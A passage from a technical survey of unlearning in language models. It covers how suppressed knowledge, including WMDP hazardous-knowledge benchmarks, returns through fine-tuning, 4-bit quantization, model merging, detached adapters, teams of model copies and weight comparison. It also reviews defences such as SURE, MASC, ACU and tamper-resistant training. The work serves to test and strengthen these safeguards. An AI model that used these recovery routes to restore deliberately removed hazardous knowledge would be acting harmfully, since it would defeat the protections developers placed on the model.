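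$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\frac{a^f_j}{a^r_j}, \qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\frac{a^r_j}{a^f_j}, \qquad \text{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D)$$

Here a^f_j and a^r_j are the input's activity on forgotten and retained text, D contains the squared changes to the weights, and cos measures how well two patterns match. The full formula adds a small constant to avoid division by zero. The score's correlation with recovery was −0.78, or −0.74 when the paper's own method was excluded. The score distinguishes edits to selected weights from changes spread over the whole model, but it is little help in judging which of two spread-out methods is better.

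The proposed repair, a form of pruning, sets to zero the weights that matter most for forgotten text and least for retained text. It lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, and accuracy was 41.7% after fine-tuning on the retain set. When the model was unlearned with RMU instead, the same fine-tuning raised accuracy from 47.9% to 55.2%. But pruning also cut the model's MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, and accuracy on the forgotten subject was still well above guessing. The argument about inactive inputs is also weaker when someone can train on forgotten text, because that text activates those inputs again.

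Linear connectivity is also a limited guide, because models can evidently share a region of the loss landscape and still differ greatly in what an outsider can detect. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) agree that most unlearned language models reach a different kind of solution from the one retraining reaches. But on a path between two models unlearned using RMU with different random seeds, the scores for forgotten and retained news stayed nearly constant while a measure of privacy leakage swung between −100 and +100, its full range.

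### Directions that relearning restores first

A layer's activations are a list of thousands of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B), and principal component analysis finds the directions in which they vary most. When Xiao and colleagues measured activations on forgotten text, a few dominant directions accounted for most of the variance. Unlearning changed the activations mainly along these directions. Relearning reversed the changes along these directions most, often by more than 90%. The pattern was the same for gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, with full fine-tuning and with adapters.

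Two theorems explain why this might happen. According to the first, the squared change that unlearning makes along a direction is roughly proportional to the variance σ² of the activations along it. The second gives the fraction of that change that relearning reverses after T steps:

$$\text{fraction reversed}\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T}$$

where c is a positive constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 95% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 3% along the second, and it would need 100 times as many steps to reach 95% there. Xiao and colleagues add that even very long relearning may fail along minor directions, because different examples pull the weights different ways and their effects cancel out.

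The proofs assume that the activations are a linear function of the weights near the original model, and that the relearning text has the same dominant directions as the forget set. They also assume that a training step on one example shifts the activations on every other example by about the same amount. If this were strictly true, selective unlearning would be impossible, because every change would also affect retained text. The theorems are therefore best read as a rough account of relative speeds.

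Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the average activation and the top few dominant directions from the activations before computing the forget loss, so unlearning has to use the remaining directions. MLP Breaking is a forget loss that pushes MLP outputs away from their original directions. Sondej and Yang's technique, CIR, filters dominant directions out of the weight updates. The table shows WMDP accuracy, in per cent, after the held-out-facts test.

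| Method | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity, with MCU | Biology | Biology, with MCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 54.6 | 53.9 | 49.8 | 48.7 |
| RMU and CIR | 50.5 | 43.3 | 47.6 | 39.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 37.2 | 31.6 | 29.7 | 26.4 |

MCU achieved little alone, but adding it to CIR lowered the scores by a further three to eight points. With MLP Breaking, most of the improvement came from CIR, but with RMU, adding MCU lowered the scores more than CIR had. When Xiao and colleagues compared models that had forgotten equally well before relearning, MCU still lowered the final scores from 38.9% to 32.6% in cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% in biology.

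To check that the dominant directions were responsible, they removed the same number of middle-ranking or random directions instead. This left the cybersecurity score at about 37% and the biology score between 29% and 30%, no better than CIR without MCU. One result fits the theory less well. When MCU left the average activation in place, the biology score rose to 35.4%, which is worse than without MCU, even though the theorems cover only variation around that average.

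SAM also did better when added to MLP Breaking and CIR. It lowered the cybersecurity score to 28.5%, further than MCU did, although MCU did better on biology. Xiao and colleagues conclude that SAM's benefits are limited and inconsistent, which is fair overall but not for this combination.

### How the explanations fit together

The accounts based on steepness and on dominant directions are closely related. In Xiao and colleagues' simplified model of fine-tuning, a change to the weights shrinks to about e^(−ηκT) of its original size after T steps, where η is the learning rate and κ is the curvature of the relearning loss along that change. They interpret CIR as placing forgetting where this curvature is low. SAM flattens a different loss, the forget loss, around the unlearned model, but in both cases how well forgetting lasts depends on how strongly fine-tuning pulls the weights along particular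 directions. A lookup step that many facts share, such as the standard opening of TOFU's name answers, could well be one of the dominant directions. If so, the retrieval account and the dominant-directions account describe the same thing.

The distance account instead implies that two equally large changes should last about equally long. The comparison of NPO and RMU contradicts this for language models. Distance may still matter at the extremes, because if unlearning barely changed the weights, there is little to undo. NPO moved the three-billion-weight Llama about 150 times as far as the radius SAM used on Zephyr-7B, so ordinary fine-tuning could plausibly move a model well outside the region that SAM protects.

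An attack in Xiao and colleagues' paper helps show whether unlearning only disrupted a shared lookup or changed the model more deeply. The attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce the original's MLP activations on some of the forgotten facts. If unlearning had only disrupted a shared lookup, this training should also restore the held-out facts. It did after gradient ascent, where accuracy returned to 58.6% on cybersecurity and 64.7% on biology, slightly above the original scores. After MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU, accuracy reached only 28.7% and 28.0%. The retrieval account fits gradient ascent well, but it doesn't explain why the newer combination resists the attack. Training generative probes on models unlearned with MCU would show whether their inner layers still contain the answers.

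The causal tests of these explanations also vary in quality. Hong and colleagues changed components directly, though by copying in activity from the original model. The best controlled test on unlearned language models compares removing equal numbers of dominant, middle and random directions, because it changes only which directions MCU removes. Adding SAM or pushing the weights away alters the proposed cause, but also much else, including the model's general performance, so a good result doesn't show which change was responsible.

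Most of these tests treat slower or weaker recovery as success, which can mislead. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a network that learned an artificial grammar and was then fine-tuned on a version with some rules deleted. Longer fine-tuning made the deleted rules less probable, so the network needed more steps to relearn them. At the lowest level of the grammar, relearning took longer than learning from random weights. A model can therefore be slower to relearn something than a model that never learned it, simply because it must first undo the suppression.

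## Recovery through quantization

Forgotten knowledge can also return without further training or access to the forget set, when someone rounds an unlearned model's weights to save memory.

### How rounding erases a small change

A simple quantizer takes a block of weights, finds the largest absolute value, and replaces each weight with the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

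N is the number of bits. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 200 (real weights are far smaller, but only the proportions matter). At 4 bits the step is 200/8 = 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. At 8 bits the step is 200/128 = 1.5625.

If unlearning moves a weight from 3.0 to 3.5, the 4-bit copy stores 0 either way, so the change is lost, but a move from 12.2 to 12.7 changes the stored value from 0 to 25. A change of 0.5 survives only if it crosses a rounding boundary. For a randomly placed weight, the chance is 0.5/25, or 2%, at 4 bits, where stored values are 25 apart, and 0.5/1.5625, or 32%, at 8 bits, where they are 1.5625 apart.

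Quantizing to 4 bits preserves the average change, since 2% of the weights move by 25, which averages 0.5 per weight. But the other 98% are the same as in a quantized copy of the original model, and the 2% have changed 50 times as much as unlearning changed them. The standard deviation of the change is about 3.5 at 4 bits and 0.7 at 8 bits, so the average change of 0.5 is much harder to detect at 4 bits.

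Unlearning tends to change a model's weights only slightly because developers combine a low learning rate with a retain loss. MUSE's peak learning rate is 0.00001, a thirtieth of the rate Meta used to train Llama 3 8B.

### The first results on MUSE

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, first reported how much unlearning quantization can undo. They used gradient ascent and NPO to make models unlearn MUSE's news articles and Harry Potter novels. They tested each method by itself, combined with ordinary training on the retain set, and combined with a KL penalty that keeps predictions on the retain set close to the original model's. Models unlearned with either of these retain losses kept on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. The table shows the Harry Potter scores.

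| Model | Word-for-word repetition: full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | Retained questions: full precision → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | – | 13.6 | 74.5 → 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 44.2 → 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 → 51.3 |
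| NPO | 0 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 → 17.8 |
| NPO, retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 58.6 → 53.2 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1 → 50.4 |

The quantized original and retrained models are the controls. Quantization made the original model repeat less of the Harry Potter novels and barely affected the retrained one, so quantization alone does not make a model recite them. The text that came back must have been in the unlearned models' weights. The quantized original, which scored 85.3, is also the right baseline for measuring how much returned. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, the 4-bit model scored 75.6, or 89% of that baseline.

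The same model's score on retained questions rose from 33.7 to 51.3, almost exactly the quantized original's score. Rounding reversed both the forgetting and the side effects of unlearning, as one would expect if it had returned most weights to their values in the quantized original.

Plain gradient ascent seems to resist recovery through quantization only because it destroyed the model. With no retain loss to limit changes to the weights, the model scored zero on retained questions as well as forgotten ones, and quantization did not repair it. NPO alone also scored zero on both at full precision, but quantization partly repaired that model and restored some of the novels' text.

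More careful quantizers did not help. GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to choose how to round so that the model's outputs change as little as possible. On the news articles, NPO with a KL penalty scored 34.1 for repetition with simple rounding, 32.8 with GPTQ and 31.6 with AWQ. The sample text is usually general, such as Wikipedia, so the rounding is not chosen specifically to preserve how the unlearned model behaves on forgotten passages.

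The share of weights that round to the same value does not fully explain these results. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) compared a Llama 2 model before and after gradient ascent with retain training. The stored values were the same for 99.94% of weights at 4 bits and 99.0% at 8 bits, yet Zhang and colleagues found that forgetting by the same method survived 8-bit rounding. Changes to about 1% of the stored weights can apparently be enough to preserve forgetting. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) proposes a similar measure, the "bin-change fraction", or the share of edited weights whose stored value changes. It is useful for diagnosis, but it can't replace testing the quantized model.

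### Does the jump always happen?

Other teams have had mixed results. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) found that 4-bit rounding raised the repetition score on Harry Potter from 0 to 49.2 after unlearning with NPO and a KL penalty, and from 0 to 71.3 after SimNPO.

Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, ran the same six methods as Zhang and colleagues and mostly saw scores on the material meant to be forgotten fall at 4 bits. This was partly because some of their models had forgotten little to begin with. NPO with retain training scored 54.6 for repetition on Harry Potter before rounding and 41.2 after, whereas Zhang and colleagues' version had started at 0.4. But gradient ascent with retain training scored zero both before and after rounding, so weak initial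 forgetting can't explain why its score didn't rise. Whether scores jump after rounding evidently depends on how a developer tunes the method as well as on which method it is.

Recovery also depends on what gets rounded. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, used gradient ascent on an adapter to make Llama 3 8B forget part of TOFU. When they simulated 4-bit rounding of the adapter, accuracy on the forget set rose from 2.8% to 26.2%. When they merged the adapter into the model and used a standard 4-bit format, they saw no recovery. The simulation may be a poor guide to ordinary quantization, because at 8 bits it gave zero accuracy on the forget set for every method, even for models that had barely forgotten anything at full precision.

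### Larger changes to fewer weights

If small changes vanish, a developer can make larger ones. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, raises the learning rate to between 5 and 20 times MUSE's usual value. Applied to the whole model, this would do too much damage, so SURE first measures how strongly the forget loss depends on each module, such as one layer's attention part:

$$s_i=\lVert\nabla_{\theta_i}L_{\text{forget}}(\theta_0)\rVert$$

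It then updates only the modules with the highest scores, between 1% and 10% of them, and leaves the rest unchanged.

On Harry Potter, SURE lowered the 4-bit repetition score from 66.0 to zero for NPO with retain training, and from 70.9 to 16.1 for NPO with a KL penalty. In the second model, it reduced recitation of the text but removed little knowledge of the story. At 4 bits, that model scored 36.9 on questions about the novels, about the same as the quantized original (36.8) and well above the quantized retrained model (24.1).

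The loss of utility varied. For NPO with a KL penalty, rounding cut the score on retained questions from 49.4 to 34.9. Adding SURE to gradient ascent with retain training lowered the score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, from 6.7 to zero even before rounding. Zhang and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on the settings.

### Remedies from 2026

*QUAIL* tries to make forgetting survive by changing the model's outputs more. Di Gennaro and colleagues designed margin self-correction (MASC) for speed, but they also tested it at 4 bits. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) set a minimum size for each weight change. The table compares these remedies with SURE. Lower scores mean that less of the forgotten knowledge remains, and a dash means the paper gives no score.

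| Remedy | Test | Before → after 4-bit rounding | Quantized original | Quantized retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURE (NPO, KL penalty) | Harry Potter, repetition | 17.6 → 16.1 | 85.3 | 13.6 |
| SURE (NPO, KL penalty) | Harry Potter, questions | 37.8 → 36.9 | 36.8 | 24.1 |
| QUAIL (best setting at 4 bits) | News, repetition | 0 → 24.2 | 36.2 | – |
| QUAIL (best setting at 4 bits) | News, questions | 20.5 → 47.4 | 54.4 | – |
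| MASC | News, repetition | 1.1 → 5.8 | 46.4 | 20.1 |
| MASC | News, questions | 19.4 → 28.8 | 54.3 | 35.4 |
| MASC | Harry Potter, repetition | 0.9 → 0.9 | 94.0 | 14.0 |
| MASC | Harry Potter, questions | 30.9 → 25.5 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| Forgetting That Sticks | WMDP biology, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 → 39.0 | – | – |

**QUAIL** adds a loss that penalizes the unlearned model when its score for a possible next token, z′, stays within 0.5 of the original model's score, z:

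$$L_{\text{hinge}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\left(0,\tfrac12-|z'_k-z_k|\right)$$

Here K is the number of possible tokens. Mishra and Mehreen's results on news articles do not support the claim in their abstract that the method preserves forgetting at 4 bits. Without the extra loss, the 4-bit model scored 24.4 on repetition and 49.5 on questions. With it, repetition scores ranged from 24.2 to 37.0 and question scores from 47.4 to 53.1, depending on the settings.

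Two weaknesses in the loss could explain this. Raising every token's score by 0.5 satisfies the loss but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Many tiny weight changes can also add up to a large change in the scores while moving few individual weights across a rounding boundary.

**MASC** lowers the score of each forgotten token only until it no longer stands out from the model's other top candidates. It measures the margin

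$$m=\beta z_y-\log\sum_{v\in S}e^{\beta z_v}$$

where y is the forgotten token, S contains the k highest-scoring alternatives and β sets how much the strongest of them counts. Training stops once few enough tokens in a small sample of the forget set exceed a chosen margin. This limits exact copying. If at least 90 of a passage's 100 tokens each have a probability of at most one half, the model writes the whole passage with probability at most 0.5^90, which is less than 10^−27. The bound applies to the model before rounding and gives no assurance about questions on the same content.

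MASC has the best 4-bit results of these remedies on MUSE, with all four scores below or close to the quantized retrained model's. However, at full precision the model scored only 23.1 on retained news, against 54.9 for the original. On Harry Potter it scored 65.3, against the original's 69.1. The 4-bit results cover only forgotten material, so they don't show how useful the quantized models were.

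Di Gennaro and colleagues do not explain why MASC's unlearning survives rounding. The reason may be that it trains an adapter at ten times MUSE's usual learning rate. Abitante and colleagues also propose combining an adapter with a high learning rate as a remedy, and they merge the adapter into the model before rounding. This worked well in one case, where the 4-bit model unlearned by gradient ascent with a KL penalty scored almost zero on both Harry Potter tests and 50.3 on retained questions, close to the quantized original's 51.1. On the news articles, the same method made the model forget hardly anything, even before rounding.

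**Forgetting That Sticks** first estimates which parts of the model contribute most to the forgotten answers, and restricts unlearning to ten MLP layers. Within these layers it leaves alone the weights that matter most for the retain set. After training, it enlarges every change that is too small to survive:

$$\Delta\theta_i \leftarrow \delta_i\,\text{sign}(\Delta\theta_i) \quad\text{if } 0<|\Delta\theta_i|<\delta_i$$

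The minimum δ for the MLP weights of Llama 3.1 8B is about 0.00084. By the paper's estimate, unlearning spread over the whole model can change each weight by only about 0.000002 without harming performance on the retain set.

A change of size δ can still disappear when the model is quantized, although the paper describes survival as guaranteed by construction. The paper uses NF4, a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced levels, and δ is the width of the narrowest interval, so a change of that size can be lost in a wider one. The implementation also only approximates δ, to within a factor of ten.

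On WMDP's biology questions, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 43.0% after unlearning with the new method, and to 39.0% after quantization. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that quantization strengthened the forgetting. But they did not test a quantized version of the original model, and quantization lowers most scores a little, so the last four points could reflect a general loss of accuracy rather than more forgetting. The advantage over NPO is small. NPO's accuracy was 44.3% after unlearning and 42.3% after quantization, and its MMLU score was 56.3%, compared with 57.3% for the new method. On Qwen3-8B, accuracy with the new method was still 58.1% after quantization, so much of the knowledge remained available.

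The minimum size made a difference, mostly by strengthening forgetting at full precision. Even without it, rounding restored no accuracy, which was 51.3% before rounding and 50.5% after.

Concentrating the weight changes doesn't always preserve forgetting after quantization. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) changes a few weights heavily, and 4-bit rounding had little effect on forgetting in Llama 2 7B and none in Gemma 7B. *TULIP* (2026) also makes very localized changes, but its forgetting lasted at 8 bits and weakened at 4.

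### Does surviving quantization predict surviving fine-tuning?

How well an unlearning method withstands quantization is a poor predictor of how well it withstands relearning. Quantization rounds the weights regardless of what the model unlearned, while relearning follows the gradient toward the unlearned material. In Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers, some methods withstood quantization but failed against relearning.

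RMU shows a similar pattern in language models. In Di Gennaro and colleagues' tests, rounding lowered RMU's repetition score from 27.2 to 21.8 on news and from 11.1 to 8.4 on Harry Potter. Yet RMU did badly in Deeb and Roger's held-out-facts test. The two results come from different models and material, so they are weaker evidence than results from running both tests on one model.

Khan and Sohel tested both quantization and fine-tuning on one model. After unlearning by gradient ascent, its accuracy on the forget set was 2.8%, which rose to 26.2% with simulated 4-bit rounding and to 43.6% after 50 steps of fine-tuning. *RepSelect* (2026) compared several unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions and found that, for every method, fine-tuning on text from the forgotten domain recovered at least as much as quantization or fine-tuning on harmless text. Quantization was therefore the easier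 test for unlearning to pass, at least in these experiments.

How well unlearning survives fine-tuning depends on the training data. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that methods like NPO generally resisted training on forgotten text better, while methods like RMU better resisted training on unrelated tasks.

If a model's score on the forgotten material stays level or falls after quantization, that is weak evidence of removal, because quantization may only have made the model worse. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) quantized 150 unlearned models to 4 bits, and many of them reproduced less of the expected text afterwards.

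As a further check, Sadhu and colleagues measure how much unlearning changes the contributions of the parts of the model that produced the forgotten answers. Their method scored 1.14 on the biology questions, where zero means no change. But SimNPO scored 1.43 while cutting the model's MMLU accuracy to 29.5%, so a high score can also come from general damage. The team's main experiments did not include fine-tuning, which would have tested more directly whether the knowledge was gone.

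## Merged models, adapters and shared copies

Fine-tuning and quantization can bring back forgotten knowledge by changing an unlearned model's weights. The knowledge can also return when someone shares only part of the system that suppressed it, or combines the unlearned weights with weights that still contain it.

### Filters and detachable adapters

Some unlearning methods don't change the language model at all. *CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026) puts a small second model in front of it. This second model turns each deletion request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a sentence, and the system stores it. When a user asks a question, the system compares the question's embedding with the stored ones and refuses to answer if the closest match is similar enough. Otherwise the language model replies as usual.

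A deletion therefore takes effect at once and leaves the model's other knowledge intact, however many requests arrive. Bae and colleagues call this behavioural unlearning, which aims only to keep flagged information out of the answers, as opposed to parametric unlearning, which changes the weights. If the developer protects Ilona Varga's birthplace this way and then publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them gets the original model. Publishing the filter too would help only with users who chose to run it, and others could use the stored embeddings to check guesses about what the developer had deleted.

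An adapter is part of the calculation inside the model, but it is just as easy to leave out. If W is one of the original model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where B and A are small matrices that the developer trains while W stays fixed. Without the adapter, the model is back to W exactly, as with the switchable adapters in *MLUBench*. In O3, a similar method that Bae and colleagues describe, a separate detector decides how strongly the adapter acts on each question, so a copy forgets only if its user runs the base weights, the adapter and the detector together. A developer can avoid this by adding BA to W and publishing only the sum. The update then travels with every copy, although quantization may still erase it.

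### Merging with a model that still knows

Merging is common. According to *Model Merging*, about 30% of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM leaderboard are merges. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a commercial model with 111 billion weights. The company built it in two rounds, each time training six specialist models in areas such as code, mathematics and safety, and then merging them.

Let θ_o be the original weights and θ_u = θ_o + u the unlearned ones, so that u is the unlearning update. Averaging the two models with weight λ on the original gives

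$$\lambda\theta_o+(1-\lambda)\theta_u=\theta_o+(1-\lambda)u$$

Merging an unlearned model with the original, with weight λ on the original, removes a share λ of the unlearning update. Someone merging in good faith has little reason to use the original, but merging with a fine-tuned version of it dilutes the update just as much. If the original's weights are θ_o, the unlearning update is u and the fine-tuned version's weights are θ_o + f, the merged weights are θ_o + (1 − λ)u + λf. If six specialist models are averaged equally and only one has been through unlearning, a sixth of the update is left. A company that builds models by merging specialists, as Cohere does, would be safer unlearning after the last merge.

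Some merges keep the whole unlearning update, u. If the second model is descended from the unlearned one, both contain u, and averaging preserves it. Task arithmetic, another common method, adds the models' changes to the base instead of averaging the models. This gives θ_o + α(u + f), which contains all of u when α = 1, though f may still interfere with its effect.

The share of forgotten answers that returns need not match the share of the update that is removed. If, as a simplification, the log-odds of the answer "Szeged" fall in a straight line from 4 in the original model to −8 in the unlearned one, the original gives the answer 98% of the time and the unlearned model 0.03%. Removing a quarter of the update raises this only to 0.7%, but removing half raises it to 12% and removing three quarters to 73%. Real networks are non-linear, so the log-odds may not follow a straight line. A long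 passage is also less likely to return in full than a short answer. If each token of a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.95, the model writes the whole passage less than 8% of the time, but would give a one-token answer with the same per-token probability 95% of the time.

Cheng and Amiri tested language models at points along the line between the original and unlearned weights. Behaviour could stay close to the original's for much of the distance to the unlearned model, with strong forgetting only past a threshold. On MUSE, word-for-word repetition fell before knowledge of the content did. If the threshold lies near the unlearned end, mixing in even a small share of the original weights could bring back much of the knowledge. However, the experiment mixed each unlearned model only with its own original. There seems to be no published test of whether forgotten material returns in the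 more usual case, where a user merges an unlearned language model with someone else's fine-tuned one.

Merging a fine-tuned model with its base model sometimes restores skills lost in fine-tuning, which offers a loose analogy for the recovery of unlearned knowledge. *Model Merging* cites models fine-tuned for bioacoustics and robotics that regained their ability to follow instructions this way. *MergeBench* (2025) found that merged models retained base knowledge better than models trained on several tasks at once, probably because merging limits how far the weights move. But *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) found no reliable benefit from averaging three fine-tuned models with their base models. Even a small share of the base made two of them worse, and the third improved only slightly. Harmon and colleagues suspect that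 the weights had moved too far apart. Unlearning usually moves the weights much less, so averaging may undo it more smoothly, but these studies covered skills lost by accident, and deliberately suppressed facts may behave differently.

Merging unlearned models with each other appears to be safe. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) compared a model that had unlearned a full forget set with one that had unlearned only a small part of it, and forgetting stayed about constant along the line between their weights. In an unlearning competition, *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) merged two complementary unlearned models to balance forgetting against retained knowledge. Cheng and Amiri averaged several models from a path between two unlearned ones, and the averaged model withstood fine-tuning on Wikipedia text better than a model unlearned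 with NPO alone.

### Exact deletion by subtraction

The same algebra can help a developer who plans for deletion in advance. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, fine-tune a base model M_0 separately on each person's data. Person c contributes an update τ_c, and the merged model M is the base plus all the updates. To delete person p, the developer subtracts one of them:

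$$M=M_0+\sum_c\tau_c, \qquad M-\tau_p=M_0+\sum_{c\neq p}\tau_c$$

The result is the same model the procedure would have produced without that person's data, so the deletion is exact and needs no added noise.

Storing every update would take too much space, so the developer keeps only the sum. When someone requests deletion, the developer fine-tunes on that person's data again to reproduce their update, τ_p. The second run must match the first exactly, which requires the same random seeds, software and hardware. The developer also has to keep the person's data until it carries out the deletion.

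Using a separate update for each user saves a lot of computation when users ask to be deleted. In one experiment with 500 Twitter users, deleting all of them in turn takes 500 small training runs. Retraining on the remaining users after each request would take 499 + 498 + … + 1, or about 125,000 runs, 250 times as many.

The main drawback is that accuracy tends to fall as more models are merged, and Kuo and colleagues merged up to 2,500. Their remedy, SIFT-Masks, assigns every weight a random plus or minus sign before training, and each person's fine-tuning may move a weight only in the direction of its sign. A mask records which weights that person's training changed, and the system applies the merged changes only to those weights when serving that person. Earlier masking methods compare each update with the merged model, so a single deletion would require rebuilding every mask. In SIFT-Masks,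 each mask depends only on the random signs and one person's data, so the other masks remain valid after a deletion.

Accuracy was 5% to 80% higher than with plain merging. But each mask takes one bit per weight, so with 32-bit weights, 500 masks need almost 16 times as much storage as the model. The experiments used models with 0.7 to 1.5 billion weights.

Subtraction deletes only what fine-tuning added. If the base model's pretraining data included Varga's page, removing her update leaves that knowledge in place. People who have already downloaded the merged model could subtract τ_p only if the developer sent it to them, which would mean distributing an update trained on the data she wanted deleted.

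### Several copies working as a team

Forgotten knowledge can also surface when the model is complete and unchanged. *Does Unlearning Survive Collaboration?* (2026) tested teams of copies of one unlearned model. Three copies, the proposers, answer a question independently. One is told to answer directly, one to explain the supporting facts, and one to approach the question from another angle. A fourth copy, the aggregator, reads their messages and writes the final answer.

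The models had to forget 20 TOFU authors and were tested on 200 questions about them that were not in the training data. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Each score is the percentage of words in the correct answer that also appear, in the same order, in the model's answer.

| Method | Forgotten authors, direct answer | Forgotten authors, team answer | Retained authors, team answer |
|---|---|---|---|
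| NPO | 25.7 | 42.5 | 40.8 |
| SimNPO | 16.2 | 28.6 | 52.1 |
| SalUn | 12.6 | 22.4 | 55.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 9.7 | 18.2 | 39.1 |
| ACU (the new method) | 9.3 | 12.5 | 55.6 |

With all seven existing methods in the study, models revealed more when they worked in a team than alone, and the same happened with Qwen and Gemma models. Part of the increase comes from longer answers, which are more likely to contain the right words. SimNPO's answers averaged 48 tokens when the model worked alone and 62 in a team. When the researchers counted correct facts instead of matching words, SimNPO's exposure was 14.9% alone and 20.9% in a team, about half the increase in the table.

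The proposers' messages revealed more than the final answers. As a control, the researchers trained a model to suppress forgotten facts only in direct and final answers. Teams using this model gave final answers that scored 11.9%, but a separate model that read the whole exchange could reconstruct answers that scored 41.8%. An aggregator may leave out a fact that a proposer has stated. Several messages can also combine to reveal a secret that none of them contains alone. Suppose a secret has three independent parts with ten possible values each, and each message reveals one part. Reading one message gives a 1/100 chance of guessing the whole secret, and reading all three reveals it.

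Such combinations were uncommon. In 14 of the 200 questions, the reader recovered every fact from the control team's pooled messages but not from any single message, and a check of the text confirmed that the messages held complementary clues in ten of these. Usually a single message contained most of what leaked. The most revealing message for each question scored 34.6% on average, compared with 42.1% for all three together. This matters most where users or other software can see the intermediate messages.

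The proposed training, Aggregation-Conditioned Unlearning (ACU), uses this kind of reader. The reader tries to reconstruct the forgotten answer from each message, from all the messages together and from the full exchange. Training makes messages less likely if they reveal more than alternatives sampled at the same point, with the most weight on whichever of these three views leaks most. It also penalizes the model if its answers about retained authors get worse. ACU lowered what the reader could reconstruct from the full exchange to 19.3%, and the share of facts recovered fell from 34.2% to 18.7%. The ACU model refused 5.2% of harmless questions, compared with 25.4% for the control.

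It is unclear how close this comes to removal. A retrained team, whose model had trained only on the retained authors, scored 21.4% with the same reader, slightly worse than ACU. But when the researchers cut the reader's answer limit from 96 tokens to 64, the retrained team scored 9.8% and ACU 14.3%. The share of facts recovered from the retrained team also fell from 19.0% to 3.6%, so these scores depend heavily on the reader's settings.

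The model had learned about the invented authors through an adapter, and the unlearning continued training that adapter. Removing the adapter would therefore have removed both the knowledge about the authors and the unlearning. In a model that learned the facts in pretraining, removing the adapter used for unlearning would have brought them back.

### Comparing the old version with the new

*Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) reports that someone who has both the original model and the version released after unlearning can extract deleted text more successfully than someone with only the original, even if the deletion was exact. The experiments used Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B with material from MUSE, TOFU and WMDP.

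Anyone who kept a copy of the original model can compare it with the unlearned version, and the differences help show what knowledge the developer removed. The formal guarantee does not cover an observer who has the original.

Exact deletion by merging makes a comparison of the old and new weights unusually revealing. Subtracting the new weights from the old gives τ_p, the update learned from the deleted person's data, and adding τ_p to the base model gives a model fine-tuned on that data alone. With open weights, anyone who kept the old version can do this. Handling several requests in one release would mix their updates together, making it harder to tell whose data had changed.

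## Training a model to resist relearning but still learn

A developer can't stop other people from fine-tuning a released model, but it can simulate some of that fine-tuning before release and train the model to withstand it. This approach starts from a model that already has the hazardous knowledge, whereas *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters hazardous text out of the pretraining data. It also aims to do more than remove the knowledge. A model retrained without the material would learn it at a normal pace if someone taught it, but the strongest of these defences are meant to prevent the model from learning it even then.

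### One round of rehearsal

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced tampering attack resistance (TAR). They assume an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them for, say, 500 steps, but can't afford a significant share of the compute that pretraining took. The developer begins with ordinary unlearning, using a method similar to RMU. It then repeats the following round 750 times:

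1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker might, with data and settings drawn from a prepared list.
2. Measure how well the copy now handles text from the forget set.
3. Calculate which small change to the copy's weights would make it do worse on that text.
4. Apply this change to the weights meant for release, together with a change that protects performance on the retain set, and discard the copy.

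If d(θ) is the change that a simulated attack makes to the weights θ, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attacks}}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(\theta+d(\theta))\right]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where L_TR is low when the attacked copy does badly on the forgotten subject. An exact gradient would have to trace how all 64 steps of the attack depend on the starting weights, which is expensive. TAR treats d(θ) as a constant instead, which is why step 4 can apply the copy's gradient directly to the original.

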